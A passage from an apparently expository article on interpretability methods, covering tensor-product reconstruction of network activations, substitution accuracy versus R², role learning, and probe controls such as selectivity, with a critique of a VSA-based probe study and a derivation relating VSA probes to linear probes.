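| Right-to-left | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bidirectional | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Neighbours | #\_M | Q\_Z | M\_# |
| Bag of fillers | present | present | present |

A bidirectional role is the number of letters before and after the filler. Neighbour roles, usually called Wickelroles after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, consist of the letter on each side of the filler, with # marking the edge of the list.

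After fitting a reconstruction model for each scheme, McCoy and colleagues passed $\hat h$ to the network's own decoder in place of $h$. With bidirectional roles, the decoder reversed at least 99.98% of the test lists in each of the ten copies. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well and left-to-right roles did badly, which makes sense because the decoder has to start with the last letter. The bag of fillers also did badly because it doesn't record order, which the task requires.

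### Two scores that can disagree

A researcher can score a reconstruction by its distance from the activation or by its effect on the network. The usual measure of distance is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation and both sums run over the test inputs. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average. Substitution accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the network still gives the entire correct output when it receives $\hat h$. The term comes from McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), who introduced reconstruction models in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*. The DISCOVER paper calls it approximation accuracy.

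In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) report both scores for six recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six tokens. On average, $R^2$ was 0.94 and substitution accuracy was 99.97%. For the simplest type of network on reversal, substitution accuracy was 100% even though $R^2$ was only 0.83, meaning the reconstruction missed about a sixth of the variation in the activations. This is possible because the decoder picks the highest-scoring token at each step, so a reconstruction error affects the output only if it changes which token scores highest.

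A reconstruction can also have a high $R^2$ but lose information the decoder needs. Suppose 98% of an activation's variance depends on which letters are present and 2% on their order. A bag of fillers could then reach an $R^2$ of 0.98, but it would contain no information about order, so the decoder would get the order of three different letters right only by chance, one time in six. This is a practical concern with language models because a few components of their activations can vary far more than the rest. When McCoy and colleagues decode text from such activations, they first rescale every component so that these few don't dominate.

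Substitution accuracy is also a harsh score for long outputs. A decoder that gets each letter right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets a whole six-letter list right only 83% of the time.

### Which roles recurrent networks use

In the 2018 experiments, McCoy and colleagues trained three kinds of network on sequences of up to six digits. Sequential networks read and write from left to right, two-way networks do so in both directions, and tree-based networks combine neighbouring digits step by step according to a given tree. Some networks copied the sequence, while others reversed it, sorted it, or interleaved it by taking digits alternately from the left and right ends. The table gives the substitution accuracies, averaged over five training runs. A digit's tree role is the path to it from the root of the tree.

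| Network and task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Tree | Bag of fillers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential, copying | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Sequential, reversing | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Sequential, interleaving | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Sequential, sorting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Tree-based, copying | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
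| Two-way, copying | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The task affects which roles fit best, even when the architecture stays the same. Left-to-right roles fit best for copying and right-to-left roles for reversing, while interleaving requires roles that count from both ends. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and a bag of fillers fits about as well as any other scheme. The structured schemes also score about 0.9 on sorting, because they can assign nearly the same vector to every role. Testing only left-to-right roles on the sorting network would therefore have wrongly suggested that it encodes the original order.

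McCoy and colleagues also paired encoders and decoders with different architectures. When a sequential encoder fed a tree-based decoder on the copying task, tree roles reached 0.88 and bidirectional roles only 0.09. When a tree-based encoder fed a sequential decoder, bidirectional roles reached 0.87, though tree roles still reached 0.53. The decoder seems to shape the vector more than the encoder does.

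No scheme worked for the two-way networks. One explanation that McCoy and colleagues consider is that these networks never learned a robust code, since they copied only 83% of sequences correctly. I'd expect that explanation to cover only part of the failure, though, because networks with a sequential encoder and a two-way decoder copied 95% correctly, and the best scheme still reached only 0.40. Such networks may use roles that nobody has tried, or a code that isn't a sum of pairs at all. (In the same paper, a bag of fillers did almost as well as the structured schemes on most tests of four sentence encoders.)

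For the reversing network, substitution accuracy without $W$ never exceeded 0.1%, which suggests that the network's coordinates don't line up with those of a plain tensor product. With $W$, accuracy was 99% for role vectors of six components, 67% for five, 37% for four and 14% for three. Exact unbinding of six positions requires at least six components.

### Comparing binding operations

A reconstruction model can bind fillers to roles by elementwise multiplication or circular convolution instead of the outer product. The 2018 paper tested all three on the reversing network, with filler and role vectors of 20 or 60 components.

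| Binding | Components | Right-to-left roles | Bidirectional roles | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tensor product | 20 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 24,000 |
| Tensor product | 60 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 217,000 |
| Elementwise product | 20 | 0.617 | 0.386 | 1,500 |
| Elementwise product | 60 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 4,600 |
| Circular convolution | 20 | 0.045 | 0.000 | 1,500 |
| Circular convolution | 60 | 0.964 | 0.066 | 4,600 |

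At 20 components the tensor product does much better than the other operations, but the comparison isn't fair because $W$ receives 400 numbers from the tensor product and only 20 from each of the others. Ten digits in six positions make 60 pairs, and 20 dimensions can't hold 60 independent contributions, whatever the operation.

With 60 components, elementwise multiplication can give each of the 60 digit-role pairs its own component. For example, the components can form ten blocks of six, one block per digit. Each digit's vector has 1s throughout its block, each role's vector has a 1 at that role's position in every block, and all other entries are 0. The product of a digit's vector and a role's vector then has a single 1, in a different place for each pair. It is therefore unsurprising that elementwise multiplication matches the tensor product at this size.

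The low score for circular convolution with bidirectional roles must come from training. Bidirectional roles include right-to-left roles as a special case, in which all roles with the same number of digits to their right share a vector, so a solution that scores 0.964 existed, but gradient descent didn't find it.

These scores can't show which operation a network uses. Both compressed products are linear functions of the tensor product, and $W$ can learn either function, so a tensor product model can fit a network that uses any of the three. McCoy and colleagues accept this in the DISCOVER paper because their claim covers the whole family of codes that bind by multiplying and bundle by adding.

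### From small networks to language models

After 2018, other researchers applied the method to BERT, an early transformer from Google, and some of the original team applied it to recurrent networks that follow simple commands. The DISCOVER paper of August 2026 extended it to much larger models. It starts with four small architectures: a recurrent network, a feedforward network, a standard transformer and a "bottleneck" transformer. A standard transformer gives its decoder one vector per letter, so each vector may need to encode only that letter. The bottleneck version gives the decoder only the first vector, which has to encode the whole list.

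McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks of each architecture on each of three tasks (copying, reversing and interleaving letters), and fitted five role schemes to each network, for a total of 600 reconstruction models. With bidirectional roles, the lowest average substitution accuracy was 0.973, for the bottleneck transformer on reversal, and the other eleven combinations of architecture and task exceeded 0.99. The neighbour scheme did worse in every combination although it has 729 roles and the bidirectional scheme has only 21, so extra parameters alone evidently don't produce a good fit.

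This test needs a decoder that works from a single vector, and language models don't have one, so McCoy and colleagues train one. They take the activation on the full stop after a sentence or list and train a six-layer transformer to write out the preceding text from it. They then give the decoder the reconstruction in place of the original activation. They do this at five depths in each of seven models: GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-14b, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma-3-27b.

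For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reader recovered every sentence from both the real activations and reconstructions with subject, verb and object roles. For lists of three to five nouns, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real activations. Roles defined by the preceding word did much worse, even though there were 301 of them and only 12 bidirectional roles. Bidirectional roles also did clearly better than grammatical ones in sentences with more varied syntax, so the activations at the full stop seem to encode mainly word order.

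On these varied sentences, the reader often did better with reconstructions than with the activations it was trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, it recovered 71% of sentences from the activations and 96% from the reconstructions. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the activations follow the role-filler structure imperfectly, while the reconstructions follow it exactly. Fitting by squared error should also help, because it moves the reconstruction towards the average contribution of each pair, which removes noise that would otherwise cause the reader to make errors.

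On either account, the 71% is a better guide than the 96% to how much of the sentence an activation holds, because the reconstruction model receives the correct words as input and can supply a word that the activation represents only faintly. Substitution accuracy doesn't show this difference because it compares the output from the reconstruction with the right answer rather than with the network's own output. For the sentence encoders, the 2018 paper instead measured how often a classifier made the same prediction from the reconstruction as from the original, so a prediction that was wrong from the original but right from the reconstruction would count as a disagreement.

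The separate reader also leaves open whether the language model itself can work with the reconstructions. McCoy and colleagues tested this in GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- choosing the valid conclusion of a syllogism
- predicting the output of a short Python program
- turning an active sentence into a passive one
- changing a sentence from past to present tense
- turning a statement into a question

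They replaced the activations at all 25 layers for every input token, except in text that was the same in every prompt, and let the model write its answer from the replacements.

The most successful scheme assumed that each activation holds its own token and all earlier ones, with roles based on the structure of the task. For example, in "The spy helped the poet", "spy" has the role "subject noun, as seen from the verb" in the activation on "helped", and the role "subject noun, as seen from the object noun" in the activation on "poet". With this scheme, the model's accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task. Its normal accuracy was 76% on syllogisms and at least 94% on the other tasks. Schemes in which each activation holds only its own token did worse, so the model's answers depend on what activations contain about earlier tokens.

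This is strong evidence that the activations fit a role-filler description, but the description contains a lot of human analysis. For each task, McCoy and colleagues wrote a parser that assigns roles such as "second letter of the list stored in x" before the fitting begins. The reconstruction model is given this parse, so its success doesn't show that the language model represents every distinction the parser makes. Editing one role-filler pair at a time tests this more directly. The experiments also took a lot of compute, over 3,000 GPU hours for this one model.

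### How much of the activation remains unexplained

Zhang and McCoy call their reconstruction models tensor product encoders. Besides the recurrent networks, they fitted encoders to three language models and three embedding models (which are trained to turn a text into a single vector), using sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef." For the language models, they used the final-layer activation at the full stop.

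| Model | Type | $R^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ModernBERT | embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | language | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | language | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | language | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because they weren't trained to represent sentences at the full stop. The data allow a more specific explanation, because the sentences are all 29,645 combinations of 77 subjects, 5 verbs and 77 objects, and nothing else varies. The three words therefore completely determine the activation, so the unexplained variance can't come from the topic, the tense or anything else outside the hypothesis.

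The filler and role vectors are also large enough to give each of the 159 pairs an arbitrary contribution. Unless training stopped short of the best fit, the missing quarter to third must come from combinations of words, which a sum of separate contributions can't express. That would be unsurprising at the final layer, where the model uses the activation to predict the next word. The word after "the judge will call the lawyer" may depend on the judge and the lawyer together.

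### Learning the roles

In all these experiments the researcher chooses the roles. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2020) let the model choose them in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*. Their method, ROLE, adds a small recurrent network that reads the input and produces a set of weights for each filler. The filler's role vector is then a weighted average of the vectors $\rho_j$ in a learned table:

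$$r_k = \sum_j a_{kj}\, \rho_j.$$

Gradient descent trains the weights $a_{kj}$ along with the other parameters, and extra penalties push each filler towards a single role. Soulos and colleagues applied ROLE to a recurrent network that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The roles it learned reconstructed the network's activations well and allowed targeted edits.

Learned roles help when no scheme on the researcher's list works, as with the two-way networks. But they are only numbered entries in a table, and someone still has to work out what role 7, for example, means. They also weaken the test, because the network that assigns the roles reads other words too. A role can come to mean "first item, when the second is a verb", and the contribution of a pair then depends on its neighbours after all. A small table of roles limits this. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues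 specified the roles by hand because they wanted to know how networks represent a known structure. Learning the roles would have mixed that question with the question of what the structure is.

### What each direction misses

Structure can be easy to decode even when the reconstruction is poor. In Qwen3-8B, where $R^2$ was 0.71, ordinary linear probes that Zhang and McCoy trained on the same activations identified the subject correctly in 99.9% of test sentences.

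Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee easy decoding either. For one of their sequence-reversing networks, $R^2$ was 0.93 and substitution accuracy 99.96%, yet a linear probe identified the first token only 59% of the time. The network's own nonlinear decoder identified it reliably. Presumably the first token contributes so little to the activation that the unexplained 7% of the variance can obscure it for a linear probe.

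McCoy and colleagues suggest checking whether a successful hypothesis contains too much by removing parts of the model until accuracy drops, though they don't do this themselves. The 2018 scores for the copying network allow a small version of this test. Dropping the count from the right reduced substitution accuracy from 0.99 to 0.87, so the network seems to use that count, but less than the count from the left.

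Reconstruction makes later interventions easier. The fitted model gives each role-filler pair's contribution in the activation's own coordinates, so a researcher can subtract one pair and add another. A researcher with only a decoding map would have to invert it first.

Recovering the tensor product from an activation is harder. In Zhang and McCoy's recurrent networks, the activation typically has 256 numbers and the tensor product 4,096, so many different tensor products give the same activation. When both had 400 numbers, the inverse of $W$ recovered the tensor product from the model's own reconstructions, but not from the real activations.

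The reason is that $W$ shrinks some directions almost to nothing, and inverting it magnifies any error in them. If $W$ multiplies a direction by 0.01, its inverse multiplies by 100, and an error of 0.05 in the activation becomes an error of 5 in the tensor product. Zhang and McCoy therefore use a regularised inverse:

$$W_\lambda^+ = (W^\top W + \lambda I)^{-1} W^\top.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, this multiplies the same direction by about 1 instead of 100, and the error stays at 0.05. But the method then recovers little of any real information in that direction. Zhang and McCoy choose $\lambda$ by searching for the value that best recovers the known tensor products of 128 inputs, and they found this choice crucial.

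## Controls that show what a high score means

In the analogy experiment, the output of the Hyperdimensional Probe has an average cosine of 0.88 with its target, and 93% of its components have the right sign. Some of this agreement could come from the way the target is constructed, from associations the probe learned during training, or from words that any network would pass along. Each possibility needs a different control to rule it out.

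### The score floor

Bronzini and colleagues used randomly permuted activations as a null model and got a cosine of 0.500 and a binary accuracy (the share of components with the right sign) of 0.750. They noticed that the outputs were nearly constant, at about −0.88. They treat 0.5 as an empirical baseline and don't derive it, but it follows from sending ties to −1. Three quarters of the components in a two-pair target are then −1, so a vector with the same negative value in every component gets 75% of the signs right and has a cosine of 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5 with the target.

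The match also indicates how Bronzini and colleagues handled ties. If they had given ties random signs or left them at zero, a constant vector would have a cosine of about 0 with the target. They almost certainly set ties to −1, as Torchhd, the library they used for their codebook, does in its documented examples. If so, their targets also contain the unwanted product of the two pairs.

Rescaling the published averages so that the constant vector scores 0 and a perfect output scores 1 gives

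$$\frac{0.927 - 0.75}{1 - 0.75} = 0.71 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.878 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.76.$$

By this measure, binary accuracy ranges from 0.66 for Pythia to 0.75 for Llama 3.1. Bronzini and colleagues call an error in 6% of components negligible given how much noise a VSA tolerates, which is fair for cleanup. But as a measure of fit, the 6% should be compared with the 25% error of a vector that contains no information.

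Probes with the same average accuracy can also behave very differently. A probe that is perfect on 71% of inputs and outputs a constant on the rest would have an average accuracy of 0.93, and so would a probe that gets 7% of the signs wrong on every input. A histogram of per-input scores would show the difference.

The floor for a bundle equals the probability of a tie, which is 0.5 for two items, 0.375 for four, and zero for any odd number. In the question-answering experiment, where the number of concepts varies, the null model's cosine was 0.24. The real probe's was 0.53 for Llama 3.1, or 0.38 after rescaling.

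Even without quantisation, a null model can have a cosine well above zero. Bronzini and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of active features, and the null model's cosine was 0.58, presumably because the activations share a large component. Subtracting the average training target from both vectors before taking the cosine removes this kind of floor, much as $R^2$ does for reconstruction models.

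### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well by learning the answers itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied this with probes that predict parts of speech. Most words usually have the same part of speech, so a probe could identify the word from the activation and memorise its label without using any grammatical information in the activation.

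To measure how well a probe can do this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be label 17. They drew the labels with the same frequencies as the real ones and trained the same kind of probe on the new task. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

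The results for ELMo, an early language model, show why a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. An MLP here is a network with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate, but the large MLP can memorise nearly anything. On another task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, an MLP did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

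Hewitt and Liang also tried to make the probes more selective. Smaller hidden layers, less training data and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) each helped at some settings. Early stopping and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help. The Hyperdimensional Probe relies on those last two methods and a small weight decay. Its hidden layers have 4,096 units, more than the number of words in its codebook.

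Making the probe linear wouldn't remove the problem. If a linear function can recognise "Mexico" in the activation, a linear map can add any chosen vector when Mexico is present, including the vector for Mexico ⊙ peso. The linear probe's 71% control accuracy in the table shows that such lookup tables work in practice.

### What selectivity can't separate

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Its method, which probes a language model by prompting it, reached 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels. It would have ranked last in the comparison on selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

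The objection is a good one, because a probe must recognise a word before it can look up the word's random label, and it gets that information from the activation. Control accuracy therefore depends both on the probe's memory and on how easily it can read the word's identity. Hewitt and Liang found signs of this. Part-of-speech accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. A layer with higher selectivity therefore doesn't necessarily encode more grammar.

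*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that low selectivity leaves the source of the real score unknown. The probe could have scored well by memorizing, but the network may still represent the property.

The method is still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each word a fixed random part of speech, as Hewitt and Liang did. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) adds the sensible precaution of training the control probe for the same number of steps as the real one.

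*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a chain of reasoning will work when the researchers patch it into another run of the model. States from earlier in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the success rate of each position but breaks the link with individual states. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by 0.28 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. (The scale is the probability of ranking a successful state above a failed one.)

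Shuffling labels and fixing random labels are different controls. If a researcher shuffles labels across inputs, nothing the probe memorises in training helps on new inputs, so even a probe with unlimited memory scores at chance. Fixed random labels stay the same from training to test, so they test whether a probe can score above chance by memorising.

### Did the probe find "peso" or supply it?

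When the probe recovers "peso" in the analogy study, it may have detected only "Mexico" in the activation and produced the currency it had learned from its training targets.

The probe had many chances to learn the currency, since each word appears about 150 times in the corpus on average. Bronzini and colleagues split the analogies at random into training, validation and test sets, which almost guarantees that a pair in the test set also occurs in other analogies in training. For the main experiments they use a new template, "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to", and read the activation on "to" instead of the colon. This shows that the probe doesn't depend on the punctuation it saw in training. But the pairs are the same, so having memorised the currency helps the probe just as much as before.

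Bronzini and colleagues also run two controls on Llama 3.1, where the probe normally retrieves the answer 89.1% of the time. Feeding randomly permuted activations to the trained probe gives 8.0%, and querying its output with concepts unrelated to the input gives 9.9%. They describe both as control tests of the kind Hewitt and Liang proposed, but neither trains a probe on random labels.

Neither control excludes memorising. A probe that reads "Mexico" and supplies "peso" from memory needs to read "Mexico", so it fails on permuted activations. It also has no reason to output a pair unrelated to the input. The two explanations predict the same low scores. (Both scores are in fact surprisingly high, since guessing at random from 2,996 words would be right 0.03% of the time. The probe may favour frequent answers even when it has nothing to go on, but the paper doesn't examine this.)

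Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly quantify how well their precautions work, and that no probe can give certainty because nobody knows independently what an activation contains. Besides the new template, they offer two main defences.

I don't think training the probe to produce VSA vectors rather than the final labels does much to prevent memorisation. The codebook is fixed, so Mexico ⊙ peso is always the same vector of 4,096 signs, and a network can memorise it like any other label.

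Some words also belong to several pairs. Australia, for instance, goes with Canberra, English and Australian, so the key alone doesn't determine the answer. The probe sometimes retrieves a value from the wrong domain, such as the language when the analogy is about capitals. Bronzini and colleagues regard these cases as traces of memorised associations and find them in only about 2% of inputs. But that figure includes only the memorised associations that give a wrong answer. A memorised pair from the right domain counts as a success, and the example pair usually shows which domain is needed.

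For half of the inputs, the right answer wasn't among Llama 4's five most likely next words, yet the probe recovered the key and answer in 70% of these cases. Bronzini and colleagues suggest that the model represents the answer but doesn't output it, partly because it often predicts a space instead. A probe that had memorized the answers would also succeed in these cases, so the result fits both explanations.

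These figures are some evidence that the probe doesn't rely on memory alone. Over all inputs, the probe recovered Llama 4's key and answer 79% of the time, so the rate must be about 88% where the answer was among the top five. If the probe used only "Mexico" and its own memory, its accuracy shouldn't depend on whether the model succeeded, unless the same words are hard for both, as rare words might be. Comparing inputs that ask about the same key would remove much of this difference in difficulty.

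### A control task for key-value targets

A better control is to give each key a fixed random value and retrain the probe. The researcher could shuffle the currencies among the countries, so that Mexico always gets the yen:

$$y_{\text{control}} = \text{sign}(\text{Denmark} \odot \text{krone} + \text{Mexico} \odot \text{yen}).$$

The prompt and the activation stay the same. So does the first pair, because both of its words are in the prompt and the probe can recover them without memorising anything. Shuffling within a domain keeps each currency about as frequent as before. A country that appears in several domains gets a separate random value in each.

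Suppose the real probe recovers "peso" in 89% of cases and the control probe recovers "yen" in 85%. The selectivity is only 4 points, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the language model had the answer. If the control probe recovered "yen" in only 20% of cases, memory would be a poor explanation of the real probe's score.

But real pairs may be easier to memorise than random ones. Mexico, Argentina and Chile all use pesos, and their activations probably resemble each other, so a probe can learn one rule for all three. Shuffling currencies country by country destroys this regularity and makes the control unfairly hard. Giving all the peso countries the same random currency would be fairer.

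### Splits by pair and by key

Holding out pairs tests for memorisation more directly, but it's easy to leave a concept out of training entirely, and Bronzini and colleagues note that their probe can't extract a concept it has never encountered. The codebook vectors are random, so if Mexico never occurs in training, the examples of other countries don't help the probe predict Mexico's vector.

Holding out only the pair doesn't solve this when binding is elementwise multiplication. Suppose the training set pairs Mexico with Spanish and Argentina with peso, but never Mexico with peso. The vector Mexico ⊙ peso is then nearly orthogonal to every training target. A linear map can't produce this product, even if the activation encodes both words perfectly. A nonlinear probe would have to learn to multiply arbitrary codebook vectors, which would be hard with only a few thousand training pairs. Failure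 on this split would therefore be hard to interpret.

A target with fixed roles avoids the problem:

$$\text{question} \odot \text{Mexico} + \text{answer} \odot \text{peso}.$$

When the pairing of Mexico with the peso is held out of training, the probe can still learn the term for Mexico from other questions about Mexico, and the term for the peso from other countries that use pesos. The held-out pair is a new sum of these familiar terms. If the probe recovers that sum, it can't have memorised the pair.

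To hold out the key as well, the researcher can drop the first term and use only answer ⊙ peso as the target. The probe then never sees Mexico in training, in any domain, but it does see pesos with other countries. This split is stricter because the probe can't have learned anything specific to Mexico. It requires a corpus where each value has several keys, so it works for languages and some currencies but not for capitals.

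A probe could still score well on either split by relying on similarity between activations. If it has learned to answer "peso" for Argentina and Chile, it might do the same for Mexico just because Mexico's activation is similar to theirs. Countries make better test cases when the countries with the most similar activations have different values. A simple baseline gives each held-out country the value of the training country with the most similar activation.

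### Choosing the query after seeing the answer

Bronzini and colleagues try unbinding the probe's output with different words from the prompt and combinations of them, compare the results with the context words and the target, and keep the best candidate. Because the comparison includes the target, the target helps determine which query is used to find it.

The threshold of 0.1 practically excludes random hits. If a search tried a thousand queries on a random vector, the right answer would pass the threshold in about one search in ten million. But the search can still find the right answer in the wrong pair. If the probe's output contained Argentina ⊙ peso instead of Mexico ⊙ peso, unbinding with Argentina would return "peso", and a search that included Argentina could count this as a success. Bronzini and colleagues use words from outside the prompt in 1.4% of cases on average.

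In the published results, the probe retrieves the answer in 83% of cases on average, and in 76% it recovers the answer together with its proper key. Always unbinding with the key should therefore score about 76%, so the search inflates the score by perhaps seven points. The difference is nine points for GPT-2 and four for Llama 3.1. This isn't enough to explain the high scores, but fixing the query in advance would make them easier to interpret.

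### Untrained networks and token embeddings

Even a network with random weights preserves a good deal of information about its input. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* trains only the input and output embedding layers of transformers and leaves everything in between random. These networks learned several tasks, including a key-value lookup in which the right output for "a 1 b 2 c 5 b" is 2. If so little training is enough for this task, a probe's success on a trained network doesn't show that the network learned anything relevant.

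The control is to run the same prompts through a randomly initialised copy of the network and train a new probe on its activations. This would be particularly informative in the analogy study, because "peso" isn't in the prompt and an untrained network has not learned to connect it with Mexico. If the new probe still recovers "peso" on the original split, the connection must come from the probe.

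A low score from the untrained network is harder to interpret, because the network may have mixed the words so thoroughly that the probe can't recognise Mexico and so has nothing to look up. Measuring how often the probe recovers the key helps to check for this. If Mexico is readable in both networks but peso only in the trained one, the memory explanation becomes much weaker.

Token embeddings, the vectors that a network assigns to its input tokens before the first layer, are another useful baseline. A probe that gets only the embeddings of "Denmark", "krone" and "Mexico" shows how much of the score the later layers account for. Adding the embeddings discards their order, while concatenating them preserves it, so concatenation gives the stricter baseline for a hypothesis about roles.

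Unlike random weights, token embeddings are trained, so the one for Mexico may already contain information about pesos. If this baseline scores high, the experiment gives no reason to credit the later layers with that information, but the score doesn't necessarily mean that the probe memorised the answer.

### Codebooks, role labels and seeds

A random codebook may happen to suit or hinder a particular set of concepts. This shouldn't matter much with 4,096 components, because the largest cosine between any two vectors in a codebook of 2,996 entries should be only about 0.08. With 256 components it would be around 0.3, which is enough to confuse some concepts with each other. Retraining the probe with a few different codebooks is a simple check, and it matters more when the vectors are short.

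Retraining with wrong role labels tests whether the score depends on the roles in the hypothesis. The researcher has to shuffle the roles separately for each input, because swapping "subject" and "object" in every target only exchanges two random vectors. With shuffled roles, a map that identifies the three words of "cats chase dogs" can do no better than spread each word evenly over the three roles. Without quantisation, this gives a cosine of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, with every target. A score near 0.58 with the correct roles would mean that the map recovers the words but not their roles.

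Finally, a confidence interval should account for dependence between inputs. For Llama 3.1, Bronzini and colleagues report a retrieval rate of 0.891 with a 95% interval from 0.889 to 0.893. That is about the width obtained by treating all 114,099 inputs as independent, but the inputs reuse the same pairs. If there were 1,500 pairs and success depended only on which pair the analogy asks about, the interval would be eight or nine times as wide, from 0.875 to 0.907. Resampling pairs instead of inputs accounts for this reuse.

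Such an interval still describes only one trained probe. Retraining it with different random seeds shows how much the score depends on the starting weights and the order of the training data. The control needs repeating too, because one set of random labels may be easier than another. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which looks for geographical knowledge in language models, repeats its control with permuted targets ten times and averages the results. For numerical predictions, it reports the share of the control's error that the real probe removes, the same calculation that turned 0.93 into 0.71 above.

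| Control | What it excludes | Worrying result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant output | a score that comes from the target's construction | the real score is close to the constant's |
| Fixed random values, probe retrained | memorised key-value pairs | the probe recovers random values about as often as real ones |
| Held-out pairs or keys, with fixed-role targets | memorised key-value pairs | accuracy falls to that of guessing from similar keys |
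| Query fixed in advance | a search guided by the answer | retrieval drops sharply |
| Untrained network | information that random weights pass on, or that the probe supplies | the score is close to the trained network's |
| Token embeddings alone | information available before the first layer | the later layers add little |
| Several random codebooks | a lucky choice of vectors | the ranking of models or hypotheses changes |
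| Roles shuffled for each input | a score that comes from the fillers alone | the correct roles do little better |
| Several seeds, pairs resampled | a lucky training run or choice of pairs | the difference from the control is within the interval |

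## When a VSA probe is a set of ordinary linear probes

The simplest alternative to a VSA probe is to train one linear probe for each role on the same activations and read off the subject, the verb and the object directly. The controls described so far vary the inputs, the targets and the network, but don't include this comparison. If the VSA probe's map is linear and minimises squared error, it follows algebraically that the VSA probe is this set of linear probes plus a little noise.

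### The derivation

Let the columns of a matrix $H$ be the activations for the training inputs, with a constant 1 appended to each so that the map can include an offset. Let $Z$ be a table of 0s and 1s with a row for each role-filler pair and a column for each input. The column for "cats chase dogs" has a 1 in the rows for cats/subject, chase/verb and dogs/object, and 0s elsewhere. Let the columns of $B$ be the bound vectors for the pairs, such as cats ⊙ subject for cats/subject. Bundling sums the bound vectors for the pairs in each input, so the targets are the columns of $Y = BZ$.

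Ridge regression finds the map $M$ that minimises $\lVert MH - Y\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. (Ordinary least squares is the case $\lambda = 0$.) The solution is

$$M = Y H^\top (HH^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} = B\,\big[\,Z H^\top (HH^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}\big] = BW.$$

The bracket, $W$, is the ridge solution for predicting $Z$ itself. Each of its rows is a linear probe that predicts whether one role-filler pair is present, and the rows for all the fillers of one role make up that role's probe. The codebook appears only in $B$, so it doesn't affect what the map extracts from the activations.

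To read the output, the researcher multiplies it by a role vector $r$ and takes the dot product with each filler vector $f$. Since $f \cdot (r \odot Mh)$ equals $(r \odot f) \cdot Mh$, the score for a pair is the dot product of the output with that pair's column of $B$. Dividing by $D$ and collecting the scores for all pairs gives

$$s = \tfrac{1}{D} B^\top M h = G\,W h, \qquad G = \tfrac{1}{D} B^\top B.$$

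$G$ contains the overlaps between bound vectors. Its diagonal entries are 1, and with random vectors the other entries are typically about $1/\sqrt{D}$. Each VSA score is therefore the linear probe's score for that pair plus crosstalk, which is the sum of the other pairs' scores, each multiplied by a small overlap. Scoring by cosine divides all the scores for an input by the same number, so cleanup picks the same filler as it would without the division.

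The same argument applies to binding operations other than elementwise multiplication. With circular convolution, $B$ holds convolved vectors, and unbinding moves across the dot product in the same way. With tensor products of orthonormal roles and fillers, $G$ is the identity matrix, so the VSA scores equal the linear scores. With random vectors, the researcher can still remove the crosstalk by multiplying the output by the pseudoinverse of $B$, as long as the bound vectors are linearly independent.

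A high score from a linear VSA probe therefore shows that ordinary linear probes would score well too. It isn't evidence that the network binds by multiplication, because the probe would have given almost the same answers with any set of nearly orthogonal target vectors.

### How much the crosstalk matters

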